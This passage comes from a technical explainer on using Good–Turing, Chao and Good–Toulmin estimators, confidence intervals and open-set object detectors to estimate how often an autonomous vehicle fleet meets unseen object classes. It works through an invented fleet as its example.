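The formula assumes that an error rarely produces the same false species twice, so the higher counts are more trustworthy. The first term comes from an inequality that gives a lower limit for the expected number of singletons, and the second corrects for that limit being too low. In a sample of viral DNA from pig faeces, the formula cut the number of singletons from 8,025 to 2,831. Removing the false singletons also shrinks the sample, so the estimated missing mass fell less sharply, from about 80% to 59%.

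Chiu and Chao tested the formula on simulated communities of 2,000 species, with a 10% chance of misreading each individual as a new species. The corrected count was close to the true value, though too low for small samples from very uneven communities. *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) offers an alternative that also predicts the true singletons from the other counts. In Chiu and Chao's comparison, a method that uses the ratios of successive counts gave far too many singletons in the most uneven communities. Objects on roads are also very unevenly distributed, with thousands of cars for every sofa.

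A fleet also has much smaller counts than a DNA sample. The invented fleet has $f_2$ = 14 and $f_3$ = 9. The formula would give 18.5 singletons if $f_4$ were 6, and about −2.5 if $f_4$ were 2. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data*, a study of insect diversity, also found that sparse data could produce negative results, and had to adjust the method.

Fleet staff can do better by watching the recordings again. Two people could check thirty singletons, one clip each, in an afternoon. The formula is more useful as a warning. If it gives far fewer singletons than the tally, the labels need rechecking. Chiu and Chao describe another warning sign, a singleton count that keeps rising as the sample grows. In their simulations, this happened when there were errors, but without errors the count eventually fell. A road with a great many rare classes could also keep producing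 singletons, so a rise alone does not prove that the labels are wrong.

Staff should not automatically delete classes that appear only once, because that would make the Good–Turing estimate zero. According to *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics*, one common program for cleaning DNA data removes sequences that appear only once and another keeps them, which can bias the resulting diversity figures. More careful cleaning can also remove too much. In *PCR Biases Distort Bacterial and Archaeal Community Structure in Pyrosequencing Datasets*, removing false species greatly improved estimates of the number of species when species were about equally common, but led to severe underestimates when they were not.

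### Novel objects that nobody notices

Rewatching the singletons will not reveal a novel object that staff missed or assigned to a known class. In Bogdoll and colleagues' recordings, for example, their classifier labelled a large box as a truck.

The correction for missed encounters is simplest on a held-out drive, where staff count novel encounters directly. If they notice a share $r$ of them, the true rate is the observed rate divided by $r$. For example, if staff notice six encounters in 20,000 miles and $r$ = 0.75, the true count is about eight, or one every 2,500 miles.

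To estimate $r$, two people can watch the same footage separately. If the first notes eight novel objects and the second notes six of those eight, the second person's $r$ is about 75%. This is probably too high, because both people will miss objects that are hard for anyone to notice, such as a dark tyre at night.

Dividing $f_1$ by $r$ is less straightforward in the original log, because the result is a fair estimate for classes missing from the staff's list but too high for classes missing from the recordings. The first group also includes classes that the vehicles filmed and nobody noticed. Suppose the invented fleet's staff notice only half of the encounters with rare objects. Half of the 30 singletons disappear, but some classes met two or three times now appear once. That leaves about 25 singletons on average, plus a few from classes met more than three times. Dividing by 0.5 gives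 at least 50 in a million.

### How well software finds unknown objects

In practice, people can't watch 100,000 miles of video closely, so software will have to pick out candidates for them to check. The value of $r$ then depends heavily on the software's recall, the share of unknown objects it finds.

*UNCOVER* (Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for unknown objects that is fast enough to run in a car. It was trained on driving images mixed with photographs of everyday objects, and it has an extra class for anything unknown. It also predicts how much of each box contains objects of any kind, so it can keep a box that clearly contains something even when no class fits. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box is at least half of the area they cover together, and the detector may propose up to 100 unknown objects per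 image.

Schmarje and colleagues also tested Grounding DINO, which searches images for objects by name, using a list of names that language models had suggested. It is too slow for a moving car, but speed matters much less for searching an archive. However, it may miss objects that are not on the list.

*Addressing Open-set Object Detection for Autonomous Driving perception* (Bunel, Guériau and colleagues, 2024) presents ADOS, a detector that estimates whether the area under a box is road or other drivable ground and reports at most ten unknown objects per image. *NEST* (2026) is a detector for general images.

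| Detector | Unknown objects in the test | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| UNCOVER | Bins, bags, animals, trailers and caravans in Cityscapes | 15.7% |
| UNCOVER | Traffic lights and signs in BDD100K, left out of training | 39.4% |
| UNCOVER | Lost cargo in Fishyscapes | 58.6% |
| UNCOVER | "Obstacle" images from SegmentMeIfYouCan | 77.8% |
| UNCOVER | "Anomaly" images from SegmentMeIfYouCan | 93.75% |
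| Grounding DINO | The same Cityscapes objects | 30.5% |
| Grounding DINO | The same Fishyscapes objects | 74.0% |
| ADOS | Unusual road objects in CODA | 8% |
| NEST | Two benchmark tasks with general images | 29.8% and 42.5% |

The differences between UNCOVER's results come mostly from the test images. The objects in the last two sets are easy to see, while many in Cityscapes are small or partly hidden. The 93.75% may also be based on very few objects, since every result that Schmarje and colleagues report for that set is a multiple of one sixteenth. ADOS without the road score found slightly more of the CODA objects (10%), but in simulated scenes a smaller share of its detections were real unknown objects. Bunel and colleagues say that ADOS is not yet good enough for a system that affects safety.

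These percentages are generous in one respect, because a detector can raise its recall simply by proposing more boxes, as *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) points out. The usual limit is therefore 100 boxes per image, but at ten images a second that still allows 3.6 million boxes per hour of video. Many unknown objects are also missing from the test labels. When Zhang and colleagues relabelled a standard set of test images, they found over four times as many unknown objects as the original labels had.

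In another respect the percentages are too pessimistic, because they are per image and $r$ is per encounter. An object that appears in 100 frames gives the software 100 chances to detect it, and it usually looks larger as the vehicle approaches. The misses are not independent, since a detector that fails on a grey sofa against grey tarmac will probably fail in the next frame too. If they were, even a recall of 15.7% per image would make detection practically certain. The recall per encounter could therefore be anywhere between the per-image figure and nearly 100%, and a fleet's operator has to measure it on the fleet's own recordings.

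Laser scans could help, because a solid object reflects the laser whether or not a camera-based detector recognises it. Bogdoll and colleagues' pipeline finds the road in the camera image and groups the laser points from everything standing on it. It discards the groups that a laser-based detector recognises. An image classifier then compares the rest with a list of 16 ordinary things, such as cars and trees, and any group that matches none of them counts as unknown. The pipeline found a dumpster on the road, but it also flagged pieces of trees. Bogdoll and colleagues could not calculate its recall, because the Waymo data had no labels for unusual objects.

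### When vehicles upload only selected clips

In many fleets, a trigger in the vehicle, such as hard braking or an uncertain detection, selects clips to upload, and the rest of the video is lost. The uploads therefore overrepresent strange objects relative to ordinary ones.

Suppose the invented fleet uploads clips with 10,000 of its million encounters, and these include 24 of the 30 singletons. Dividing 24 by 10,000 gives a rate of about one new class in every 420 encounters, which is 80 times too high. Dividing 24 by all 100,000 miles driven, including those without uploads, gives one new class every 4,200 miles, which is much closer to the correct 3,300. The remaining error comes from the six singletons that the trigger missed.

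A poor trigger could cause far more of these misses. Hard braking by the driving software, for example, is a doubtful choice. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tested six driving models on objects that appear in the vehicle's path and found that they reacted weakly, and often barely at all.

Selected clips can also create false singletons. Vehicles may pass wheelie bins every day without uploading a clip of one, until a bin rolls into the road. The uploads then contain a single wheelie bin, although the class is common.

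No published study appears to measure how much upload triggers distort such counts. The closest evidence comes from *Vision and Language* (2026), which describes tests of a hazard detector on the COOOL videos. The researchers had to film ordinary driving themselves to get a test set in which half the frames showed no hazard.

A fleet can measure the distortion by also uploading a small random sample of its driving, regardless of whether the trigger fires. Reviewers can then see from the sample which supposed singletons are common and what share of unusual objects the trigger catches. If the trigger catches 60% of them and reviewers notice 75% of those in the uploaded clips, $r$ is 45%. Novel objects will be too rare in a small sample to measure the trigger's catch rate for them directly, so staff would have to measure it on uncommon objects, such as ladders or loose dogs, and assume that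 the rate is the same for new classes.

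## Estimating how often an unseen class will appear

Once the staff have a checked list of encounters, they can calculate the Good–Turing estimate with one division. It is harder to judge how far to trust the estimate and whether checking it with new driving would be worth the cost.

### Leaving out one encounter at a time

We derive the Good–Turing estimate by removing each encounter from the log in turn, treating it as the next encounter, and checking whether its class appears among the rest. The class is missing only when the encounter is a singleton, so the fraction of encounters that appear novel is $f_1/N$. For the invented fleet, this is 0.00003 per encounter, or one novel object about every 3,300 miles on average. If novel objects turn up at random, a vehicle has a 50% chance of meeting one within 2,300 miles and a 5% chance of driving 10,000 miles without meeting any.

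As Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, points out, each check uses a log of only $N-1$ encounters. The average value of the estimate is therefore the expected missing mass of that slightly shorter log:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{N}\right] = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)^{N-1}$$

For the full log, the exponent would be $N$. The estimate is slightly too high on average because a shorter log misses more. In the invented data, the excess is about a millionth of the estimate.

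An estimate can be right on average and still be wrong for most logs. Suppose that every class on some road is common except one, which makes up one encounter in a million. About 37% of logs of a million encounters don't contain this class. The estimate is then zero, although the missing mass is one in a million. In another 37% of logs, the class appears exactly once, and the estimate is one in a million although no class is missing. Averaged over many logs, the estimate equals the missing mass, but it is wrong in almost three logs out of four. When 30 classes appear exactly once instead of just one, errors like these partly cancel.

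### An interval from the classes met once and twice

Esty derived the best-known 95% interval for the missing mass in *A normal limit law for a nonparametric estimator of the coverage* (1983):

$$\frac{f_1}{N} \pm \frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{f_1 + 2f_2 - \frac{f_1^2}{N}}$$

The invented fleet has $f_1$ = 30 and $f_2$ = 14, so the square root is about 7.6. The interval runs from 15 to 45 in a million, or from one novel object every 6,600 miles to one every 2,200.

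The road with a single rare class helps explain the formula. Each singleton adds $1/N$ to the estimate even though its class is not missing. Each missed class adds its probability $p$ to the missing mass but nothing to the estimate. These errors have opposite signs and cancel on average, but their squares add up. The singletons contribute $f_1/N^2$ to the squared error. The missed classes contribute the sum of their $p^2$, which nobody can observe, but $2f_2/N^2$ has almost the same average. The last term under the root, 0.0009 here, hardly matters for a fleet.

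Esty's proof assumes that singletons remain a fixed share of the data as the data grow. On a real road that share falls towards zero. In *A sufficient normality condition for Turing's formula*, Zhang and Huang (2008) showed that Esty's result does not hold when the class probabilities stay fixed, and found a different condition under which a normal interval is valid. In practice the interval works best when $f_1+2f_2$ is large.

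The simulations in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* suggest what to do when it is small. The researchers drew 5,000 samples in each of many settings and checked how often several intervals contained the true value. The best overall was a rule that uses the normal interval when $\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}$ is at least 2 and otherwise switches to one based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. They chose the threshold of 2 by trial. At 7.6, the invented fleet is well above it. (The Poisson interval would run from 20 to 43 in a million, so the choice matters little here.)

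Even above the threshold, an interval can be too wide to be much use. When the staff grouped classes by how the vehicle should respond, seven singletons remained. If three other classes had appeared twice, the interval would run from 0 to 14 in a million, which would give the fleet an upper limit but almost no information about the lower one.

The same researchers tested the intervals on tweets by Ariana Grande and Jimmy Fallon. They split each person's tweets randomly into two parts, calculated intervals from one part and counted words in the other. The intervals mostly worked for words that appeared in the first part, but the second part had more new words than the interval for the missing mass allowed. The researchers suggest that some topics come up in a single tweet and never return, though they note that the normal approximation may also be the cause. If the cause is that new words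 arrive in bunches, the invented fleet had the same problem with its flock of sheep, and 15 to 45 in a million is too narrow for any fleet that has not corrected for bunching.

### When there are no singletons

If a fleet's data contained no singletons, the estimated missing mass would be zero. If no class had been met exactly twice either, the normal interval would shrink to zero, which would absurdly rule out meeting a new class on the road. The Poisson interval would still extend to $3.7/N$. After a million encounters without a singleton, the missing mass could plausibly be as high as 3.7 in a million, or one novel object every 27,000 miles.

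More data does not always fix this. In a geometric distribution, each class's frequency is a fixed fraction of the previous one's. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that for some of these distributions, at arbitrarily large sample sizes, there is at least a fixed probability that the estimate is zero while the missing mass is not. When the classes on a road follow such a distribution, few have any given rarity, so a log can easily contain none that appear exactly once.

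Even the limit of $3.7/N$ means nothing if the zero comes from a closed label list or from software that deletes classes met once.

### Estimators with less bias or less error

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* gives a formula that removes nearly all of the Good–Turing estimate's bias:

$$\frac{f_1}{N} - \frac{f_2}{\binom{N}{2}} + \frac{f_3}{\binom{N}{3}} - \dots$$

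Here $\binom{N}{2}$ is the number of pairs of encounters and $\binom{N}{3}$ is the number of groups of three. The term with $f_2$ corrects for the missing encounter in each check, and each later term, starting with $f_3$, corrects the error left by the one before it. The remaining bias shrinks exponentially as the log grows.

For the invented fleet, the term with $f_2$ is 14 divided by about 500 billion. It lowers the estimate from 30 to 29.99997 in a million, a change far smaller than the standard error of 7.6 in a million. Even in the paper's much smaller tests, the new formula had about the same mean squared error as Good–Turing, because nearly all the error comes from chance.

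The researchers therefore tried to reduce the total error instead. The expected missing mass can be written as many combinations of expected counts, some from the whole log and some from only its first part, and each combination suggests a different estimator. They searched for the estimator with the smallest squared error using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to candidates and keeps the best. Because the true class probabilities are unknown, the algorithm estimates each candidate's error from a guessed distribution, which is based partly on the Good–Turing estimate that the search is meant to improve on.

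The tests used six artificial distributions of 200 classes. The search took about seven minutes. The new estimators' squared error averaged 74% of Good–Turing's with 100 draws, 77% with 200 and 84% with 400. The weakest results came from the most uneven distribution, in which the second class is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. There the error was 103% of Good–Turing's with 100 draws and 88% with 200 and 400. Object classes on roads also vary widely in how often they appear, so 88% is probably a better guide than the average.

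Cutting the squared error by a fifth cuts the typical error by about a tenth. If that gain carried over to the invented fleet, the standard error would fall from 7.6 to 6.8 in a million. It may not carry over, since the tests had at most two draws per class and the fleet has more than 4,000 encounters per class. A single false singleton moves the fleet's estimate by one in a million, so rewatching clips for an afternoon is likely to help more than the search. The search makes most sense for a short pilot drive, such as a few hundred encounters in a new city, where unseen classes still hold much of the probability and more data would be expensive.

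### Bounds that hold for any distribution

The intervals from $f_1$ and $f_2$ are approximations, and someone judging a safety argument may want a limit that holds for any class probabilities. Kalai and Vempala (2024) collect several such limits in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, where they need them for a theorem about how often language models make up facts. For independent encounters, the probability that the missing mass exceeds its average by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2 N}$. With $N$ = 1,000,000 and a bound of 5%, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0017, nearly 60 times the invented fleet's estimate.

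Even this is too favourable, because the estimate varies by chance as well. With 95% confidence, the gap between the estimate and the missing mass is at most

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{N}}$$

which is about 0.005, or 170 times the estimate. The fleet could then promise only that its vehicles will not meet a novel object more often than about once every 20 miles. It would need nearly three billion miles of data to bring the gap down to 30 in a million.

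These limits are loose because they also have to cover roads that look nothing like the fleet's. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh showed in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) that the worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate lies between $0.608/N$ and $0.618/N$, ignoring terms negligible for large $N$. Skorski proved in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) that 0.608 is the exact constant. With a million encounters, the typical error in the worst case is therefore about 780 in a million. A better formula could not reduce this by much, since Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no method has a worst-case mean squared error below $0.25/N$, which corresponds to a typical error of about 500 in a million.

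The worst case is a road with about 1.17 million equally common classes. A log of a million encounters from that road would contain over 400,000 singletons, while the invented fleet's log has 30. Rajaraman and colleagues write the squared error for a given road in terms of the expected numbers of classes met once and twice, much as Esty does. The fleet's own counts again give a typical error of 7.6 in a million, about a hundredth of the worst-case error.

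The worst case also improves if engineers can justify a cap on the number of classes that exist. With a cap of 1,000, Skorski's result gives a typical error of at most about 29 in a million. Engineers could justify such a cap if they sort objects by a fixed set of properties, but not if they sort them by everyday names, because nobody can list every name in advance.

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* offers a compromise, a guaranteed upper limit that uses the counts in the log. Its proof treats the number of encounters as random, which suits a fleet that drives a fixed distance. The limit depends on the number of distinct classes met. For the invented fleet, which met 240, it is about 130 in a million. This is still conservative. In the simulations in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, other guaranteed 95% intervals contained the true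 value close to 100% of the time.

| 95% interval for the invented fleet | Missing mass, per million encounters | Average miles between novel objects at the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson interval | 20 to 43 | 2,300 |
| Esty's interval | 15 to 45 | 2,200 |
| Guarantee that uses the counts | 0 to 131 | 760 |
| Guarantee that uses only $N$ and the estimate | 0 to 5,100 | 20 |

I would report Esty's interval as the main result, with 131 beside it as the limit for readers who do not accept the normal approximation. All four rows still require the encounters to be independent draws from the roads in question.

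Much tighter guarantees are possible for one class at a time. The chance that a class of probability $\theta$ is absent from the log, $(1-\theta)^N$, falls to 5% when $\theta$ is about $3/N$, a result known as the rule of three. If an engineer decides to check for camels before looking at a log of a million encounters, and the log has none, then with 95% confidence camels make up at most 3 in a million encounters. If the engineer lists 1,000 classes in advance, a standard correction for asking many questions at once raises the limit to about 10 in a million for every listed class absent from the log.

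For classes nobody thought to list, *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) derives a limit on frequency that covers every unseen class at once, however many exist. With a million recorded encounters, the limit is about 14 in a million. The fleet's operators can therefore say that no single missing class turns up more often than about once every 7,000 miles. They cannot add these limits up to get the missing mass, because they do not know how many classes are missing.

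### Why no method can guarantee a small relative error

A fleet operator cares about relative error, which is the error as a share of the missing mass. An absolute error of 100 in a million is negligible if a tenth of all encounters are novel, but too large to be useful if only 30 in a million are. Absolute error is also a weak test because the missing mass shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, so even an estimate that is always zero would eventually have a very small absolute error.

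Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can estimate the missing mass (the total probability of all unseen classes) with reliably small relative error on every distribution, even with unlimited data. They constructed pairs of distributions that can produce identical data but have different missing masses.

On a hypothetical road, half of all encounters are with one class, a quarter with the next, an eighth with the one after, and so on. Each of the rarer classes consists of two subclasses, one with a quarter of the class's probability and the other with three quarters. Two versions of this road differ in which subclass of one class, say tractors, is more common. Most tractors are red on one version and green on the other.

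Suppose the log contains every class more common than tractors, some red tractors, no green ones and nothing rarer. Both versions of the road can produce this log. The missing green tractors account for either a quarter or three quarters of all tractors. Everything rarer than tractors is also missing, and has the same total probability as tractors. The missing mass is therefore either 1.25 or 1.75 times the probability of meeting a tractor. Any method must give the same answer for the same log, so on one of the two roads it will be wrong by at least 17%.

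Mossel and Ohannessian repeat this for rarer and rarer classes, each time choosing the version that the method handles worse. This produces a single distribution on which the method keeps failing as the log repeatedly doubles in size.

The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it does not show that estimates are usually bad. The proof needs only a small chance of an ambiguous log, which it shows is at least 2 in 10,000. Formally, the theorem states that the method is wrong by more than 0.01% with a probability above 0.01%. Mossel and Ohannessian say they did not try hard to find larger numbers.

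The difficulty comes from roads with few rare classes, where one or two make up most of the missing mass and the log gives no information about how common they are. When a road has many rare classes, their individual differences average out. Earlier work had shown that the Good–Turing estimate achieves a small relative error on such roads, given enough data. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* gives a sufficient condition: the expected number of classes met once grows without limit, and the expected number met twice grows no faster. The estimate is therefore most reliable, in relative terms, for a fleet that still has many classes to find.

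A fleet's operator can check whether the number of singletons has increased as the log has grown, but can't prove from a finite log that it will keep increasing. The relative standard error of the invented fleet's estimate is 7.6 divided by 30, or about 25%. With ten times as many singletons and ten times as many classes met twice, it would be about 8%.

### Counting novel objects on a held-out drive

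A held-out drive measures the novelty rate directly. Staff freeze the class list, the vehicles drive new miles within the same operational design domain, and reviewers count every encounter with a class not on the list. A new class that appears twice counts twice, because it is not added to the list after the first encounter.

Suppose the hypothetical fleet drives another 10,000 miles without meeting a novel object. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the novelty rate is then about 3 per 10,000 miles, or one novel object every 3,300 miles, which matches the Good–Turing estimate. This result would rule out rates above the estimate, but it would not show that the estimate is too high. Halving the upper limit would take a total of 20,000 miles without a novel object. If the estimate is right, the chance of that is about 1 in 400.

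The fleet is more likely to meet a few novel objects. Three in 10,000 miles of driving would give a 95% interval from one every 1,100 miles to one every 16,000, far wider than Esty's interval. To match Esty's, the fleet would need about 15 novel encounters, or roughly 50,000 new miles, half the distance in the original log. When the log is long and staff have checked its rare classes, the Good–Turing estimate gives much more precision for the effort.

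The held-out drive is better when the old log's counts may be unreliable. Reviewers only have to decide whether each object's class is on the list, so it does not matter if the old log counted one sofa twice or miscounted a flock. The fleet can also choose where and when to drive the new miles, for example in the city or season in which the vehicles will operate, where the old log may be a poor guide.

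It also gives a guarantee that Good–Turing cannot. Once the list is frozen, the missing mass is a fixed number, and each independent fresh encounter is novel with exactly that probability, however many rare classes there are and however likely each one is. With 400 novel encounters, the 95% margin would be about 10% of the rate on any road, though at the estimated rate this would take 1.3 million miles. This is consistent with Mossel and Ohannessian's theorem, which concerns the missing mass of all the data a method has used, because the frozen list excludes the fresh encounters. When the staff add the newly found classes to the list, the longer log has a smaller missing mass, which they must again estimate.

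Novel objects can also appear in groups on a held-out drive, so reviewers should count both the novel encounters and the separate occasions on which they occur.

Before paying for new miles, a fleet operator can run a cheaper version of the test on miles already driven. Staff list the classes seen in the first 80,000 miles and measure how often objects in the last 20,000 belong to classes not on the list. They then compare that frequency with the Good–Turing estimate from the first 80,000 miles alone. The comparison tests the method on the fleet's own roads, but only for the shorter log, whose missing mass is larger than the full log's.

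New driving data is most informative when it doesn't match the estimate. The hypothetical fleet should expect about three encounters with unseen classes in 10,000 miles, or 4.5 at the upper end of Esty's interval. If it had 12 separate encounters, chance would be a poor explanation, because even at the higher rate, only about one in 400 drives of that length would produce 12 or more. The staff would then need to find out whether reviewers had missed rare objects in the old log or the new roads differed from the old ones. Until they knew, they should use the higher rate.

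## Estimating how many classes are still unseen, and when to stop collecting

The hypothetical fleet should meet an object from an unseen class about every 3,300 miles, but this rate alone is not enough to work out how many classes are missing from the log. People planning data collection want to know that number, and how many of the missing classes the fleet would find in another 10,000 or 100,000 miles.

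### A lower bound on the number of missing classes

The statistician Anne Chao published the best-known formula in 1984. It estimates the number of missing classes as

$$\hat f_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The invented fleet has $f_1$ = 30 and $f_2$ = 14, so the formula gives 900/28, or about 32 missing classes on top of the 240 in the log.

The formula follows from Good's method. Together, the 30 classes met once make up about $2f_2$ = 28 encounters in a million, or 0.93 each. The missing classes together make up about 30 in a million. If each missing class is as common as the average class met once, there are 30/0.93, or about 32, of them. But the missing classes are probably rarer than that, because the rarer a class is, the more likely it is to be absent from a log rather than appear in it once. It takes more of these rarer classes to make up 30 in a million, so 32 is a lower bound.

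Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, give a short proof that carries over to encounters. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\Big[\sum_s (1-p_s)^N\Big]\Big[\sum_s p_s^2(1-p_s)^{N-2}\Big] \ge \Big[\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)^{N-1}\Big]^2$$

The first bracket is the expected number of missing classes. The other two are the expected values of $f_2$ and $f_1$, apart from factors that depend only on $N$. Rearranging gives Chao's formula with an extra factor of $(N-1)/N$, which has a negligible effect for a million encounters. The two sides are equal only if all classes are equally common.

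The proof concerns averages, so the estimate from a particular log can exceed the true number. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ vary as Poisson counts, the standard error of the estimate of 32 is about 15.

Because the formula squares $f_1$, labelling affects this estimate more than it affects the missing mass. Ten false singletons would raise the estimated missing mass by a third, but they would raise the estimated number of missing classes from 32 to 57. Splitting the label "other object" into 25 singletons would raise the number of missing classes from 32 to 108.

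Objects that appear in groups are easier to handle. Chao and Colwell record whether a species turned up in each trap or survey rather than counting individuals, partly because the animals in a herd are hard to count. A fleet can likewise record whether a class appeared in each drive. If the log consists of 1,000 separate drives, the flock of 12 sheep becomes one class that appeared in one drive. This raises the number of such classes from 30 to 31, and the formula gives 34 missing classes.

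The true number of classes may be far above Chao's lower bound. *Estimating the number of classes* (Mao and Lindsay, 2007) derives a series of bounds that starts with Chao's, each using more of the counts than the one before. For a sample of 2,586 gene fragments from 1,825 genes, most of which appeared only once, Chao's bound gives a total of about 5,900 genes. The next bound, which also uses the numbers of genes that appeared three and four times, gives 7,392. Each successive bound is closer to the true number on average, but its estimate varies more by chance.

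*A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) compares Chao's formula with many others. For the invented fleet, three of these give 30, 48 and 66 missing classes. A fourth estimates the total number of classes by dividing the number seen by one minus the missing mass. Because it treats all classes as equally common, it gives less than a hundredth of a missing class.

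Schmitz and Rahmann tested the formulas on nine simulated populations of 10,000 species and 100,000 individuals. Chao's formula was among the more accurate, although its estimates were usually too low when many species were rare or the sample was small. For one population, its estimates were too high once the sample exceeded 40% of all individuals, probably because they sampled without replacement, which the proof does not cover.

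### Why the log gives no upper limit

Suppose the road has another million classes, each of which makes up one encounter in $10^{15}$. Together they make up one encounter in a billion, so a log of a million encounters would contain none of them 99.9% of the time. Any method that gave a finite upper limit for the total number of classes would therefore be wrong on some road that fits the data equally well.

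Mao and Lindsay prove a formal version of this. If a road has 272 classes and a log contains 240 of them on average, their formula implies that a valid 95% upper limit on the number of classes must be infinite for nearly half of all logs.

An upper limit on the number of unseen classes requires an assumption about how rare the rarest class is. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) notes that statistical models for the total all assume a known minimum probability. If every class on the invented fleet's roads made up at least one encounter in 10 million, a missing mass of 45 in a million (the upper end of Esty's interval) could contain at most 450 classes. With a minimum of one in a billion, it could contain up to 45,000. The log contains no evidence for choosing between these minimums. The choice hardly matters for a risk estimate, because the missing mass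 is at most 45 in a million in both cases.

### How many new classes further driving will find

A more modest question has a better answer. Instead of asking how many classes exist, staff can ask how many new ones they will find if they drive $t$ times as far again. I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published a formula for this in 1956:

$$\hat U(t) = f_1t - f_2t^2 + f_3t^3 - f_4t^4 + \dots$$

The derivation starts with a class that turns up $\lambda$ times on average in a log of this length. The class is absent from the log with probability $e^{-\lambda}$ and appears in the further driving with probability $1-e^{-t\lambda}$. Multiplying these probabilities and expanding the second as a power series gives terms of the form $t^i e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i/i!$ with alternating signs. Apart from its sign and the factor $t^i$, each term is the probability of meeting the class exactly $i$ times in the original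 log. Summing over all classes turns these probabilities into the expected values of $f_1$, $f_2$ and so on.

For Corbet's butterflies, the estimate with $t$ = 1 is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …, or 75 new species in another two years of trapping.

If the invented fleet drives another 10,000 miles, $t$ is 0.1 and the formula gives 3 − 0.14 + 0.009, or about 2.9 new classes. This is slightly below the three novel encounters expected on a held-out drive of that length, because it counts a new class only once even if the fleet meets it twice. The typical error is about 1.8 classes by Orlitsky and colleagues' variance formula, and nearly all of it comes from chance in the new drive.

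The formula breaks down when $t$ is well above 1, because the powers of $t$ grow quickly. For ten times more driving, the first three terms are 300, −1,400 and 9,000.

| Further miles | First three terms | Their sum | Prediction if 32 equally common classes are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 − 0.14 + 0.009 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 30 − 14 + 9 | 25 | 19 |
| 200,000 | 60 − 56 + 72 | 76 | 27 |
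| 1,000,000 | 300 − 1,400 + 9,000 | 7,900 | 32 |

The partial sums are still useful as bounds because, on average, stopping after an odd number of terms overestimates the number of new classes and stopping after an even number underestimates it. If the fleet's counts are close to their averages, another 100,000 miles should bring between 16 and 25 new classes. For another million miles, the same reasoning gives a much wider range, from 16 to 300.

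The last column comes from a formula in iNEXT, a program that ecologists use. Chao's lower bound, rather than anything the fleet observed, makes the column level off at 32, which is why it looks more sensible. According to Schmitz and Rahmann, the formula is reliable only when the additional sample is smaller than the original one.

### Smoothing the series

Orlitsky and colleagues prove that dropping all terms after a fixed cut-off leaves a large error on some distributions when $t$ is above 1. If most classes have appeared about as many times as there are terms kept, the last term dominates the sum. This error usually changes sign when the cut-off moves by one, so they choose the cut-off at random and average over the possible choices, which makes the errors largely cancel. The averaging multiplies each term by the probability that the cut-off falls at or after it.

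For 200,000 further miles, $t$ is 2. One version of the method chooses the cut-off by tossing fair coins. If we toss three coins and keep as many terms as there are heads, the chance of keeping the first term is 7/8, the second 1/2 and the third 1/8. Multiplying the fleet's three terms by these chances gives 52.5, −28 and 9, so the prediction is about 33 or 34 new classes instead of 76.

Orlitsky and colleagues' rule would use seven coins for a million observations. With seven, the prediction would rise by about 15 classes if the fleet had met one class five times instead of four. Using three coins instead minimises their more detailed error bound for a log with 240 classes. That bound still allows a typical error of about 65 classes, twice the prediction. The actual error is probably smaller, but the method cannot guarantee a useful figure here.

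The general guarantee is weaker still for a fleet. Orlitsky and colleagues measure the error as a share of $Nt$, the number of further observations, since each could be a new class. The mean square of this share is at most about $N^{-1/t}$. The predictions can therefore extend to a multiple of the original sample proportional to $\log N$, and they prove that no method can do fundamentally better. To double this multiple with the same guarantee, a fleet would have to square its number of encounters, from a million to a trillion. With a million encounters and $t$ = 10, the guarantee allows an error of roughly five million classes.

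The method does better on data with many classes for the size of the sample. *Hamlet* has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them distinct, and the method accurately estimated that second number from a fifth of the text. It worked on consecutive words as well as on random ones, which is encouraging because objects on a road also come in sequence.

Schmitz and Rahmann found the smoothed estimators less dependable. They were accurate on many problems but sometimes failed to converge, and their estimates could be far too high when the sample was small. PreSeq, a program that replaces the series with a ratio of two polynomials, solved every test problem. The best programs of this kind were accurate for samples up to ten times the original size. Those simulations had ten individuals per species, while the invented fleet has more than 4,000 encounters per class, so the same accuracy may not hold for the fleet.

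### Collecting every type of scenario

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat the question of when to stop collecting as a coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set, such as every sticker in a football album. Here the items are types of driving scenario, such as a lane change or emergency braking.

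They use the same kind of simulation as Roßberg and colleagues, adding one hypothetical type with a chosen probability to the known types and their frequencies. The result is the number of scenarios needed to see every type in 95% or 99% of the runs. If the fleet has already collected more scenarios than that without finding a new type, it can stop.

Hauer and colleagues tried four sets of frequencies. Three are fictional, and the city set with six types is based on real driving data from the US. The table shows how many scenarios are needed for 95% confidence. Each column heading gives the hypothetical type's probability.

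| Known types | Rarest known type | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 15 types | 0.025 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Motorway, 45 types | 0.003 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, 6 types | 0.0019 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
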